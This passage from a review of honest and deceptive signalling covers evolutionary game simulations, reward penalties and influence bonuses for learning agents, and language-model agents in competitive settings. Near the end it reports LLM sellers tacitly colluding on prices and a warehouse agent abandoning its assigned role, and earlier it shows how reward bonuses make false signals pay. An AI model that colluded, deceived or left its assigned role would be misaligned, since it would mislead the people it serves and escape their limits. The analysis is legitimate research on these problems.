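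In the next version, senders could spend any amount on a call, and listeners responded to calls above an inherited threshold. Communication again lasted only when both sides gained from it. With P_S at 5, senders spent the most on calls when P_R was about 1, where listeners barely broke even, and spent less as P_R rose. Noble's mathematical analysis, which allowed only a few fixed call strengths, had predicted that senders would spend as little as possible throughout.

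The listener's payoffs may explain this. With P_R at 1.1, a listener gains 0.1 by responding to a true call and loses 1 by responding when there is no food, so a response threshold that is too high harms it much less than one that is too low. The sender can gain nearly 5, so it still benefits from calling loudly enough to get a response from even a very sceptical listener. Noble concludes that expensive hype and cheap whispers both evolve, but only where each side can gain from the other.

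Krebs and Dawkins's original prediction did hold when Noble made it harder for listeners to adapt. In one variant, listeners received a bonus for low thresholds, as if the same senses also helped them find food. In another, thresholds mutated at a tenth of the usual rate. Calls that benefited only the sender evolved in both variants, and they were the costliest calls of all. The result with slower mutation is puzzling, because thresholds ended up about as high as with normal mutation. In a thesis chapter, *Co-operative and competitive signalling*, Noble suggests that some mobbing calls, which recruit others for a risky attack on a predator, might persist in this way.

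In the main game, a sender with no food to report gains nothing from a false call, so the game does not test lying. When Noble changed the payoffs so that senders always benefited from a response, communication almost completely broke down. It largely recovered when a call made without food present cost five times the normal amount and the cost of an honest call stayed the same.

Listeners can also develop exploitable biases without any outside bonus. According to a summary in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, Krakauer and Johnstone simulated signal evolution with artificial neural networks in 1995. When signals were costly, listeners obtained some honest information, but senders also found signals that exploited biases in the listeners' responses. Each bias disappeared soon after senders began exploiting it, while selection and chance kept producing new ones. When signals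 were free, listeners quickly evolved to ignore them, and the exploitation ended because few biases remained. In de Bourcier and Wheeler's simulation, however, animals kept responding to bluffs that were nearly free, presumably because ignoring a display could lead to a fight.

### One price for high quality and another for low

Peter Hurd analysed a game in 1995 in which the price of a signal could depend on who sent it, and Bullock, in *An exploration of signalling behaviour by both analytic and simulation means*, extended it. A sender of high or low quality chooses between two signals. The listener wants to respond favourably to high-quality senders only, but every sender wants a favourable response. Let V_H and V_L be the value of that response to a high-quality and a low-quality sender, and let C_H and C_L be the extra amounts they pay for the costlier signal. Using that signal to indicate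 high quality is stable if

C_H < V_H and C_L > V_L

so that a high-quality sender gains by signalling and a low-quality sender loses by imitating it. Hurd had assumed that V_H and V_L were equal.

Zahavi had set two conditions for honesty: signals must be costly, and they must cost low-quality senders more. Bullock used the extended game to show that these conditions are neither sufficient nor necessary. If a favourable response is worth 50 to a low-quality sender and 30 to a high-quality one, signal costs of 40 and 20 respectively meet both conditions, yet a low-quality sender still gains 10 by lying. If the response is instead worth 30 to a low-quality sender and 50 to a high-quality one, honesty is stable at respective costs of 35 and 45, even though the signal costs honest senders more than it would cost liars.

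The same analysis weakens a common argument for the second condition. Many biologists reason that a display costs a weak animal relatively more because it uses a larger share of the animal's reserves. De Bourcier and Wheeler relied on this reasoning when they called their flat cost a handicap. Bullock points out that, by the same reasoning, food is also worth relatively more to a weak animal.

Bullock placed a sender and a listener in each cell of a 25-by-25 grid and tested 576 pairs of prices with each of three pairs of values. Populations that started honest stayed honest wherever the two inequalities held. Populations that started with random rules often failed to become honest when V_H was greater than V_L.

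Stable honesty is impossible if a favourable response is worth more than the signal costs for both high-quality and low-quality senders. In the simulations, when high-quality senders had the larger net gain (V_H − C_H > V_L − C_L), a fluctuating mixture of honest senders and bluffers could persist, and most listeners believed them. When low-quality senders had the larger net gain, most senders stayed silent, apart from repeated waves of false signals. These fluctuations resemble the cycles around a hybrid equilibrium in the Sir Philip Sidney game.

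Harris and Bullock, in *Enhancing game theory with coevolutionary simulation models of honest signalling*, studied the mixtures in more detail, with 100 senders, 100 listeners and 6,561 combinations of costs. Adding the same amount to the cost of both signals made no difference, as expected if only the difference between the two costs matters. A favourable response was worth 100 to every sender. Where the signal cost both kinds of sender less than this benefit, but cost low-quality senders more than high-quality ones, between half and three quarters of populations developed some honest signalling.

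In the example, the signal's price is 25 for high-quality senders and 75 for low-quality ones. A high-quality sender gains by signalling if receivers' belief in the signal raises the sender's chance of a favourable response by more than 25 percentage points, while a low-quality sender needs an increase of more than 75. Between those two levels, both do best by being honest, so signals become more informative and belief in them spreads. Above 75, low-quality senders also gain by bluffing. In the simulation, belief eventually collapsed, senders stopped signalling, and little changed until chance raised belief again.

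Harris and Bullock attribute the collapse to bluffers, who make the signal less valuable to listeners. Mutation and chance probably also contribute a good deal, because bluffing removes the advantage of believing the signal without making belief a disadvantage. Half of the senders are of high quality and both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the listener, so when every sender signals, a listener that believes the signal is still right half the time, and no other rule would do better.

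Catteeuw and Manderick report in *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals* that honest signalling sometimes emerges among learners even when it is not evolutionarily stable, and that honest and dishonest signals then coexist.

### Free threats and costly fights

A false signal can harm its sender even if sending it takes no effort. In a game that Magnus Enquist proposed in 1985, two animals compete for something they cannot divide. Each is either weak or strong and sends signal A or signal B, neither of which takes any effort. It then flees, attacks, or attacks only if the other stays. Under the honest strategy, strong animals send A, weak ones send B, and a weak animal gives way to any opponent that sends A. A weak animal could scare off other weak animals by sending A, but a strong opponent would attack it. If losing that fight does the weak animal enough harm,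 honesty is stable.

Researchers have disagreed about whether a mixture of honesty and cheating would evolve. In 2009, Szalai and Számadó simulated eight strategies and found some populations that were honest and others in which some weak animals bluffed. Helgesen and colleagues later included every possible strategy, changed some payoffs, and reported that no such mixture evolved. In *When honesty and cheating pay off* (2017), Számadó tried to find out which change explained the different result by combining the two studies' payoffs, costs and starting populations in different ways. These simulations allowed 36 distinct strategies.

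The larger number of strategies mattered least, since honest and partly dishonest populations still evolved readily if the first generation contained only the original eight. Starting from a random mixture of all 36 strongly favoured populations without signalling, and it reduced honesty at least as much as cheating. The values of the prize and fighting costs mattered about as much as the starting strategies. In Helgesen and colleagues' standard setting, the prize was worth 100 and losing to a strong animal cost a weak one only 50 or 70. Signalling was rare with their values whatever else Számadó changed. In one setting from a range where cheating was common, the prize was worth 22 and the same defeat cost 30.

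Számadó's results are good evidence that bluffing can persist in this game, but they overstate how often it would evolve. Számadó sampled only those values from the 2009 study at which signalling had already evolved. The eight starting strategies also favoured signalling from the outset, which Számadó defends by arguing that real threats develop from informative cues, such as the first movements of an attack.

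Some birds make threats much like those in Enquist's game. Song sparrows sing very quietly before they attack. The song takes almost no effort to produce but predicts attacks well, and researchers attribute its honesty to retaliation by rivals. Even so, some less aggressive birds threaten more than their behaviour warrants, and some aggressive birds threaten less. Számadó proposes that these differences persist because each type does well only while it is not too common.

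### Signals that stop working

In all of these simulations, senders had something definite to signal about, such as food, strength or aggression. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) instead gives agents 100 signals that refer to nothing. In each generation, 1,800 agents form random pairs. Each agent sends a signal, sees its partner's signal, and then cooperates or defects. Sending a signal lowers the agent's payoff by a fixed amount between 0 and 0.5, which is drawn at random for each signal at the start and is the same for all agents.

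Each agent inherits a probability of sending each signal and a list of the signals it responds to by cooperating, and both can mutate. Abolhasani and colleagues ran the simulation for 100,000 generations with each of three games. The table gives an agent's payoff before subtracting the cost of its signal.

| Game | Both cooperate (R) | It cooperates, partner defects (S) | It defects, partner cooperates (T) | Both defect (P) |
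|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent does better by defecting, whatever its partner does. In Snowdrift, it does best by doing the opposite of its partner, and in the Stag Hunt, by doing the same. Cooperation survived in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift but was less common than defection, and the most common encounter was between a cooperator and a defector. In the Stag Hunt, nearly everyone cooperated.

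How often agents used a signal depended more on its net payoff (its senders' average earnings minus its price) than on its price alone. This is unsurprising because the prices were so low. A defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 4 more if its partner cooperates, so even the highest-priced signal is worth sending if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating by more than one eighth.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift, no signal stayed successful for long. A signal spreads while many agents respond to it with cooperation. This is most likely when the signal is new, partly because selection hardly acts on responses to signals that nobody sends, so mutation can leave many of those responses cooperative. As the signal becomes common, defection becomes more common in interactions that involve it, and the signal attracts too little cooperation to justify its cost. Agents that send some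 other signal then do better. Senders in these simulations can switch to any of 99 other signals, each costing at most 0.5, whereas Krebs and Dawkins expected senders to overcome resistance with costlier displays.

In the Stag Hunt, an agent whose partner cooperates earns 5 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so it has no reason to exploit a successful signal. Once agents cooperate in response to all the common signals, these signals differ only in price, and the population settles on a few cheap ones.

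Abolhasani and colleagues also tried to reproduce these results with equations that track only how common each signal is and how often agents cooperate in response to it. If x is the average probability that a partner cooperates, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting changes its payoff by

(R − T)x + (S − P)(1 − x)

This equals 1 − 3x in Snowdrift, so selection should bring cooperation to about one third. In the Stag Hunt it is 3x − 1, so cooperation should spread once it exceeds one third. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is −1 − x, which is always negative, so cooperation should disappear. It persisted in the full simulation, so the averages leave out something important.

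The equations did sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma after Abolhasani and colleagues added a bonus of up to 1.4 for cooperating with senders of rare signals and a smaller bonus for sending them. They interpret the bonuses as the protection a new signal has before defectors discover it. Shared inheritance could provide this protection, since agents that send a new signal may be relatives that also cooperate in response to it. But the researchers tuned the bonuses separately for each game, so the equations show only that such protection would be enough to sustain cooperation.

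### How a signal without a meaning can mislead

A signal in this model can mislead because its meaning depends on which agents currently send it and how others respond. Suppose agents overall cooperate 40 per cent of the time, but those that send signal 17 cooperate 80 per cent of the time. When a defector sends signal 17, the probability of defection that a partner would infer falls from 0.6 to 0.2, even though the sender will defect. If the partner cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the defector earns 5, compared with 1 if the partner had known the truth and defected. The partner earns 0 instead of 1. The signal is therefore deceptive by the functional definition. If enough defectors adopt signal 17, it no longer predicts cooperation and cannot mislead anyone in this way.

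A defector in Snowdrift can exploit its partner without deceiving it. An agent that knows its partner will defect still does best to cooperate, because it then earns 1 instead of 0. The defector therefore earns 5 even if its partner knows what is coming. High turnover of signals is thus evidence of exploitation, but whether the exploitation involves deception depends on the game.

### Who pays the price

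The simulations differ most in how they charge for false signals.

| Simulation | Price of an honest signal | Price of a false signal | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Bourcier and Wheeler | proportional to the display | the same rate, so more for a bigger bluff | less bluffing at the higher price |
| Noble, senders always want a response | normal | five times normal | communication largely recovered |
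| Bullock | C_H | C_L | honesty, or fluctuating mixtures with bluffing or lying |
| Számadó | free | free to send, but a bluffer may lose a fight | honest, partly dishonest or no signalling |
| Abolhasani and colleagues | 0 to 0.5 | the same | turnover, or a few cheap signals |

A price that is the same for everyone can keep liars out only if honest senders have more to gain. Needy children do in the Sir Philip Sidney game, but cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma do not. A partner's cooperation is worth 4 to a defector and only 3 to a cooperator, so a rising price would drive out the cooperators first. The gap is larger in Snowdrift, where a partner's cooperation is worth 5 to a defector and 2 to a cooperator. Only in the Stag Hunt does a cooperator gain more than a defector, 5 against 2, but there nobody has a reason to exploit the signal.

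If a signal's cost depends on the sender's state, as in Bullock's game, honest signals can be cost-free or even beneficial. Számadó and colleagues proved this more generally. In Enquist's game, false signals become costly even though the modeller assigns them no cost. A bluffer's expected cost then depends on the other animals, because a weak animal that sends A incurs no cost unless it meets an opponent willing to fight.

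## Message penalties, lying penalties and bonuses in the reward function

In an evolving population, the cost of a signal usually represents energy, risk or a lost fight. A designer who trains agents by reinforcement learning can penalise anything that a program can measure, such as the number of symbols in a message or how far a report is from the truth. The designer can also add a bonus, for example for messages that change what a listener does. Each penalty or bonus gives the agents something to optimise besides the task, and they may do so in ways the designer did not intend.

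### A price per symbol

Messages tend to be long when the reward function doesn't penalize length. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, trained two neural networks to play a Lewis game with 1,000 states. The states varied in frequency as much as words do in a language, so the most common came up 13 per cent of the time and the rarest a thousand times less often. In the setting closest to human language, the sender could use up to 30 symbols per message from an alphabet of 40. An efficient code gives the most common states the shortest messages, as human languages do with words. The networks gave those states the longest messages, and nearly all their messages were close to the maximum length.

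Untrained senders showed no leaning towards long messages. But untrained listeners could tell the long messages apart more easily than those of any efficient code, and the sender had no reason to save symbols. Chaabouni and colleagues then gave it one by adding a charge to the loss that training minimises:

loss = task loss + α|m|

Here |m| is the number of symbols in the message and α is the penalty per symbol. At α = 0.5, the average message shrank from 29.4 symbols to 7.2, and the most common states now had the shortest messages. But training became slower and fewer runs succeeded. With an alphabet of 1,000 symbols, α = 1 produced a nearly optimal code, but at higher values of α the agents never learned to communicate. Early in training no message is useful, so agents facing a high penalty do best by saying as little as possible.

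Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, avoided this problem by making the penalty depend on accuracy. They set α, the penalty per symbol, to the agents' accuracy raised to the 45th power, divided by ten. The penalty is therefore less than 0.001 when the agents are right 90 per cent of the time, 0.064 at 99 per cent and 0.1 at full accuracy. This "lazy" sender still failed to shorten its messages when paired with an ordinary listener. That listener answers only after reading the whole message, and the few symbols that affected its answer were at the end. When the sender began to shorten its messages, accuracy fell, which also reduced the penalty per symbol.

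Rita and colleagues therefore also changed the listener's objective. Their "impatient" listener guesses after every symbol, and its loss is the average over all its guesses. This moved the useful symbols to the start of the message, and the sender could then drop much of the rest.

| Code | Mean length, all states equal | Mean length, weighted by frequency | Symbols that affect the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
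| No price | 29.6 | 29.9 | 11% |
| Flat price, α = 0.5 (Chaabouni and colleagues) | – | 7.2 | – |
| Lazy sender, impatient listener | 5.5 | 3.8 | 60% |
| Words in four human languages | 5.5 | 3.6 | – |
| Shortest possible code | 3.0 | 2.3 | 100% |

A designer can also penalize large vocabularies. *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) simulated agents that moved around a plane and told each other where to go or look. The agents were penalized for each utterance and also for using many different symbols. A strict limit below 20 symbols had worked badly because the agents got stuck with codes that didn't distinguish between different concepts. With the softer penalty, they developed separate symbols for places, actions and agents, and combined them.

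### Flat prices and false messages

The agents in these three studies shared their rewards, so none of them had a reason to lie. If they had, a flat penalty would have done little to deter lying, because a penalty enters the inequality for lying only through Δc, the extra penalty on the false signal over the honest one. Δc is zero when both messages have the same length.

A penalty per symbol can even make a lie incur a smaller penalty than the truth. Suppose that foragers have settled on an efficient code, with one symbol for the common state "nothing here" and four symbols for the rare state "food". A forager that finds food but signals "nothing here" saves three symbols, so Δc is negative. Efficient codes give common states short messages, so the penalty for reporting that nothing unusual has happened is small, whether or not the report is true.

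A fixed penalty for each message can deter lying if the honest alternative is silence. *The Signaler-Responder Game* (Bhuckory and Krishnamachari, 2024) studies a sender that sometimes needs help. If it signals a need and the listener responds, both earn 1. The sender normally loses 0.5 for each signal and 0.5 for each unmet need, while the listener loses 0.8 for each response. Both agents learn by Thompson sampling: each keeps a range of estimates of how the other behaves, draws one at random and takes the best action for that estimate. When the sender needed help in 80 per cent of rounds, it learned to signal only when it needed help, and the listener learned to respond.

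When signals were free, the sender called half of the time whether or not it was in need, and the other half only when it was in need. The listener needed at least 80 per cent of calls to be genuine to break even. When needs were common, 8 in 9 calls were genuine and the listener kept responding. When only 10 per cent of rounds involved a need, 2 in 11 calls were genuine, so the listener stopped responding and the sender's real needs went unmet.

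Any penalty above zero would remove the needless calls, but only because a needless response earns this sender nothing. If such a response were worth v to the sender, the penalty would have to be more than v but less than 1.5, which is what a sender in need gains from a response (the reward of 1 plus the avoided loss of 0.5). No flat penalty works once v reaches 1.5. The Sir Philip Sidney game has a similar range of workable penalties.

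In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026), reasoning has a cost but messages do not. Agents first signal cooperation or stay silent, then decide whether to pay a cost to give their partner a larger benefit, b. Every strategy carries a reasoning cost, γ, except two: signalling and always cooperating, and staying silent and always defecting.

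This charge, γ, applies equally to agents that signal and then defect and to agents that signal and cooperate only with others that signal, so it does not specifically penalize lying. A deceiver that meets one of these conditional cooperators earns b − γ, while a silent defector earns nothing, so deception is still worthwhile if b is greater than γ. Song and colleagues found that cooperation on networks was highest when agents picked a strategy at random about once in a thousand updates. Their averages combine values of γ from 0 to 0.3, so they do not show the charge's effect.

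### A price on falsehood

A lying penalty depends on how far a report is from the truth. Take Crawford and Sobel's sender, which observes θ and wants the listener to choose θ + b. Suppose that the listener trusts the report completely, and let e be the amount by which the sender exaggerates. If the penalty is κ times the square of the misreport, the sender minimises

(e − b)² + κe²

The derivative is 2(e − b) + 2κe, which is zero when

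e = b/(1 + κ)

With b = 0.1 and κ = 4, the sender exaggerates by 0.02 instead of 0.1. A sender that gives the listener's loss a weight of w exaggerates by b/(1 + w). This is the same formula with w in place of κ, because a trusting listener's loss is exactly e². A penalty of κ = 4 therefore has the same effect as making the sender give the listener's loss four times the weight of its own.

No finite κ makes this sender fully honest. Doubling κ to 8 still leaves an exaggeration of 0.011, because squaring a small misreport makes the penalty tiny. Other penalties do not have this weakness, and the table shows how a sender with b = 0.1 responds to three of them when the listener trusts it.

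| Penalty | Sender's exaggeration | Fully honest if |
|---|---|---|
| κe² | b/(1 + κ) | never |
| λ\|e\|, proportional to the misreport | b − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative | λ is at least 0.2 |
| A fixed charge L for any misreport | b or 0 | L is more than 0.01 |

The fixed penalty can be small, since the best possible lie improves the sender's payoff by only b², or 0.01, but it requires an exact check. If the checker's measurements can be wrong by 0.02, it has to accept reports that are 0.02 too high, and the sender can exaggerate by that much without penalty.

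The squared penalty works better when the checker makes errors. If the errors are random, with mean zero and variance σ², they add κσ² to the average penalty whatever the sender reports, so the sender's best report does not change. But they also penalize honest senders. With κ = 4 and σ = 0.1, the added penalty averages 0.04 per report, four times the loss an honest sender already bears because the listener does not choose θ + b. If silence carries no penalty, an honest sender may prefer to say nothing.

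### Listeners that allow for exaggeration

A listener that knows the sender's objective will not trust it completely. Suppose that the listener expects an exaggeration of e and subtracts it from every report. A sender that actually exaggerates by x now minimises (x − e − b)² + κx², so its best choice is x = (e + b)/(1 + κ). The listener's expectation is correct when x equals e, which gives

e = b/κ

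With b = 0.1 and κ = 4, the exaggeration rises from 0.02 to 0.025. At κ = 0.5 it triples, from 0.067 to 0.2. The listener still works out θ exactly because it subtracts the exaggeration. The sender gains nothing by exaggerating, but it cannot stop, because the listener would subtract the same amount from an honest report and underestimate θ. At κ = 4, the sender's loss is 0.0125, compared with 0.01 if it could be honest and believed.

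Under this penalty every report is false, but the listener corrects for this and is not deceived. A researcher who counted false reports would conclude that the penalty had failed, even though the reports convey more than cheap talk at the same bias, which conveys only whether θ is above or below 0.3. With a proportional or fixed penalty above the threshold in the table, honest reports and full trust are stable, so the listener has nothing to correct.

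The calculation assumes a scale without ends. On a scale from 0 to 1, a sender near the top runs out of higher reports to send. Navin Kartik analysed this case in 2009 and found that senders in different high states send the same reports, however large the penalty, so some information about those states is always lost.

Adding a second sender with opposing interests changes how the penalty works. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) models two senders who know the state and report it to a decision maker choosing between two options. In intermediate states, the senders prefer different options, and each receives a larger penalty for a bigger misreport. If a sender gains 1 from its preferred option and the penalty for a misreport of size e is ke², the largest misreport whose penalty doesn't exceed the gain is 1/√k, which is 0.5 at k = 4 and 0.25 at k = 16. In extreme states, no misreport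 within that limit would change the decision, and both senders tell the truth.

Closer to the point where the decision maker would switch options, each sender in Vaccari's most plausible equilibria sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth. How often it lies depends directly on its opponent's costs and payoffs and only indirectly on its own, because each side's behaviour in a mixed equilibrium has to keep the other indifferent, as in the hybrid equilibrium of the Sir Philip Sidney game. A designer who raises the penalty for one sender may therefore mainly change how the other behaves. If the cost rises ever more steeply with the size of the lie and the two senders are otherwise alike, a sender that lies is more likely to tell a big lie than a small one.

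Applying any of these penalties requires access to the true state. A training program has that access because it generated the state. Outside training, a checker who knew the state before the listener acted could simply tell the listener, so a lying penalty is mainly useful when the truth comes out later or when checking every report would take too much work. If the checker examines one report in ten, κ has to be ten times as large to have the same average effect.

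### Bonuses for influence

Penalties discourage communication as well as lies, and many learning agents communicate too little in the first place. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead paid agents for affecting what others do. An agent's reward becomes αe + βc, where e is now its reward from the task and c is its influence:

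c = Σⱼ KL[ p(aⱼ | m, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

p(aⱼ | m, sⱼ) is the probability that listener j takes act aⱼ after receiving message m, given sⱼ, everything else it sees. p(aⱼ | sⱼ) is the average of that probability over all the messages the sender might have sent. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. Averaged over many rounds, the bonus equals the mutual information between messages and acts.

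Jaques and colleagues tested a reward for influencing other agents in two games where selfish agents collect apples and do better as a group if they cooperate. In a version without messages, an agent rewarded for influence learned to move only when going after an apple. The others could tell from its movements whether there were apples they could not see. With a message channel, groups rewarded for influence learned faster and collected more than groups rewarded only for apples, whose messages hardly affected anyone. Even then, influence was rare, rising above its average in fewer than 10 per cent of time steps.

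They argue that messages can influence a listener only by helping it, because the listener learns only from its own task reward and can ignore any message. In support, they report that agents that were influenced more also earned more, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. But these correlations compare runs with different settings and random seeds, so influence and rewards could both have been high simply because a run went well.

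The argument also proves less than it seems to, because a listener can benefit from following signals that are mostly false, as in the earlier food example. For that example, the table shows what three senders worth following would earn from the influence bonus, and what a fourth would earn by inverting the code before the listener has adjusted. It also shows how much information each sender's signals carry about the food.

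| Sender's behaviour | Influence | Information about the food | False signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals only if there is food | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits | 0% |
| Signals in 90% of food cases and 30% of others | 0.98 bits | 0.18 bits | 57% |
| Signals in all food cases and 37.5% of others | 1.00 bits | 0.24 bits | 60% |
| Signals only if there is no food | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits | 100% |

Influence is greatest when the sender signals in half of all rounds, because the listener's behaviour then varies the most. Food is present in only a fifth of rounds, so an honest sender signals too rarely to earn the full bonus. It can earn more by adding some false signals, and the listener will still respond.

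Jaques and colleagues' experiments would probably not have revealed this problem. In one of the two games, the best results came from setting α to zero for the part of the network that chose messages, so that part learned from influence alone and had no incentive to mislead others to get apples. The researchers also note that their agents met repeatedly, so a liar would have lost its influence over time, and that one-off encounters might lack this protection.

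*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the influence bonus is the same whether or not the influence benefits anyone. Its agents maximise empowerment, an agent's control over its own future. The designer can make an agent selfish or altruistic by choosing whose empowerment it maximises. Maximising a partner's empowerment gives an agent a reason to widen the partner's options, whereas the influence bonus only gives it a reason to change what the partner does.

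### Bonuses for signalling and listening

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, divide the bonus between the two sides of the channel. The sender's part is based on the mutual information between its messages and everything it has observed and done:

I = H(m) − H(m | x)

H(m) measures how varied the messages are overall, and H(m | x) measures how varied they are given the sender's history x. The bonus is therefore high for a sender that uses many messages but nearly always sends the same one after the same history. Maximising I directly gave poor results, so Eccles and colleagues rewarded a high H(m) and held H(m | x) near a target, typically half of its maximum.

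The listener's part compares its probabilities of acting with and without the messages:

Σₐ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|

Here x′ is the listener's history with the messages blanked out, and π̄ is a prediction of what the listener would do without them. The bonus grows with the difference. The two bonuses are meant to get agents out of pooling. With these bonuses, agents that shared all their rewards learned to communicate more consistently in a search for treasure.

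Eccles and colleagues warn that most ways of maximising either bonus do not lead to high rewards. A sender can describe parts of its history that are useless to the listener, and most ways of reacting to a message do harm. They expect the bonuses only to get agents to use the channel, after which the task reward can improve the code.

The two bonuses have different effects if interests conflict. A signalling bonus discourages concealment but not inversion, which leaves mutual information unchanged. In the food example, the sender gains 0.22 a round by changing from honest signals to the 90/30 mixture, but its signals then carry 0.54 bits less. A bonus of more than about 0.41 per bit would therefore make honesty better for the sender than the mixture, provided that the food is the only thing its signals can be informative about.

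A listening bonus weakens the listener's main defence, which is to ignore unhelpful signals. Suppose the sender signals at random in half of all rounds. A listener that walks to the spot after each signal loses 0.1 a round, so it should ignore the signals. But it scores 1 on the listening measure in every round if it follows them, so any bonus worth more than 0.1 per unit makes it follow random signals. It can still learn to reinterpret an inverted code, because it earns the same bonus for reacting in the opposite way. For agents with conflicting interests, it would be safer to withdraw the listening bonus once the channel is in use.

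Mordatch and Abbeel used a bonus that depends on accuracy. Their agents guess each other's private goals from the messages, and at the end of each episode the training program subtracts the squared error of those guesses from the whole team's reward. Manipulation cannot increase this bonus, because a misled agent guesses badly. Like a lying penalty, the bonus requires a training program with access to the right answer.

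### Making messages worth following

A designer can also leave the sender selfish and require only that its messages be worth following. Economists call this requirement an obedience constraint. If φ(a | s) is the probability that the sender recommends act a in state s, and r is the listener's reward, the constraint is

Σₛ P(s) φ(a | s) [r(s, a) − r(s, a′)] ≥ 0

for every recommended act a and every alternative a′. On average, then, a listener that receives a recommendation cannot do better by doing something else. For the professor who recommends every strong student and a share x of the weak ones, it becomes 1/3 − 2x/3 ≥ 0, which gives the same limit of one half as before.

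Lin and colleagues train a sender to follow this constraint by subtracting a penalty from its objective whenever it violates it. They also extend the constraint from recommendations to all signals, because a sender that can only recommend actions loses the listener's trust after a few bad recommendations. They train simulated professors and recruiters at least 15 times with each of several methods and include the failed runs in their results.

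Without the constraint, selfish professors ended up writing meaningless letters, and nobody was hired. With it, the letters became barely credible, and professors came close to their best possible outcome, earning about 2/3 per student while the recruiter earned almost nothing. The constraint therefore helped the professor more than the recruiter. A method that trains the sender only on the listener's reward led to honest letters, which earn each side 1/3.

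A designer who wants the listener to benefit more can require a minimum gain, or margin. If the recruiter must gain at least ε per student by following the recommendations, the professor can recommend at most (1 − 3ε)/2 of the weak students, which is 35 per cent at ε = 0.1 and none at ε = 1/3. Lin and colleagues, who apply the margin to a total over pairs of signals, found that honesty increased with both the margin and the size of the penalty, until the professor was very honest.

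In a harder game on a small grid, the sender wants the listener to reach a red apple, but the listener wants a green one. Only the sender can see the apples. The sender learned to steer the listener to its own advantage, but it earned less when the listener could see more for itself. During training, the sender needed an estimate of the listener's rewards and access to the listener's policy. Someone who designs only the listener cannot impose such a constraint on other people's senders.

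### Punishment and reputation

Listeners can protect themselves if they are able to punish liars. Suppose that a listener discovers a lie with probability d after acting on it and then imposes a fine F. Because a listener that ignores the signal never discovers the lie, the sender risks the fine only when the lie works. With free signals and a selfish sender, lying pays if

q(g − dF) > 0

The probability of being believed, q, no longer affects whether a forager lies, as long as it is above zero. A forager that gains 3 from a lie keeps lying unless the chance of discovery times the fine, dF, is at least 3, so if listeners discover half of all lies, the fine has to be at least 6. Disbelief therefore doesn't help the fine deter liars, though it does help when a designer penalizes every false signal. Punishing also probably lowers the listener's own reward, and a selfish listener that will never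 meet the sender again gains nothing by it.

Withdrawing trust from a liar takes fewer resources than penalizing it. Suppose being believed is worth v to the sender in each later meeting, and the sender expects n more meetings. A single lie then benefits the sender only if g > dnv, where g is the gain from the lie and d is the probability that listeners discover it. With g = 3, v = 0.5 and certain discovery, six further meetings are enough to deter the lie. If listeners discover only half of all lies, twelve meetings are needed.

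Refusing to listen is an especially credible threat against a sender that gives the listener almost nothing. Lin and colleagues note that a recruiter that thinks ahead might refuse to hire anyone, even when the letters meet the constraint, to make the professor more honest. Under the professor's favourite policy, the recruiter would lose almost nothing by refusing, while the professor would lose up to 2/3 per student. If the professor gave in, the recruiter would earn 1/3 per student. A recruiter that considers only the current student cannot make this threat, because it hires whenever a letter makes hiring even slightly worthwhile.

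If a sender meets each listener only once, its reputation matters only if listeners tell each other about it. Lin and colleagues point out that without a system for sharing reputations, a sender can announce an honest policy and follow a different one. But a listener's report about a sender is also cheap talk. A forager that competes with an honest sender would gain by calling the sender a liar if other foragers then missed the food the sender announced.

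## Language-model agents under mixed and competitive incentives

Agents built on language models already share English, whereas evolved robots and newly initialised neural networks start with signals that mean nothing. Incentives in these experiments therefore change how agents use meanings they already share. The agents also bring habits from their training. Their developers trained them on human text, in which people bargain, flatter and lie, and then trained them to be helpful and, for the most part, truthful. If an agent lies, the cause may be the incentive, the earlier training or both.

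The simplest way to give a language-model agent an incentive is to describe it in the prompt, the text that contains the model's instructions. No reward then changes the agent's network. The agent follows a sentence such as "maximise your profit" in whatever way its training taught it to follow instructions. Some researchers instead let agents rewrite their own instructions after seeing how they did, or train the network on the messages that succeeded.

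### The same rewards, different behaviour

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, report two experiments that show how much depends on things other than the reward. In one, three agents sell identical goods that cost them 10 each. In each of ten rounds, every agent posts a price and a short message, and the cheapest seller gets the sale, or shares it if there is a tie. No prompt mentioned collusion, and the profit rule never changed. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with a plain prompt, in none of five when the prompt also advised agents to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it added a patient, reward-seeking persona to that advice. Five runs per prompt are too few to establish that the persona mattered, but the results make it risky to attribute the outcome under any one prompt to the payoffs.

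The sellers also kept promises when breaking them would have earned more. In one run all three charged 15 from the start and agreed to "work together for mutual benefit and avoid price wars". Each earned a third of the 5-point margin, or 1.67 a round. A seller that promised 15 and charged 14 would have earned 4 in that round. All three still charged 15 in the tenth and last round, when nobody could have retaliated. They may not have known it was the last, but a habit of agreeing with others would explain their behaviour just as well as concern for future profits.

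The other experiment compared models in the role of a packing agent in a simulated warehouse. The agent earned points for packing items and lost points while it waited for a picking agent to bring them. Gemini 2.5 Flash abandoned its assigned role to fetch items itself in nine of ten runs, but GPT-4o-mini never did, however low its score fell. Both faced the same penalty for idleness, so the difference must come from the models.

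### Lies that cost the team nothing

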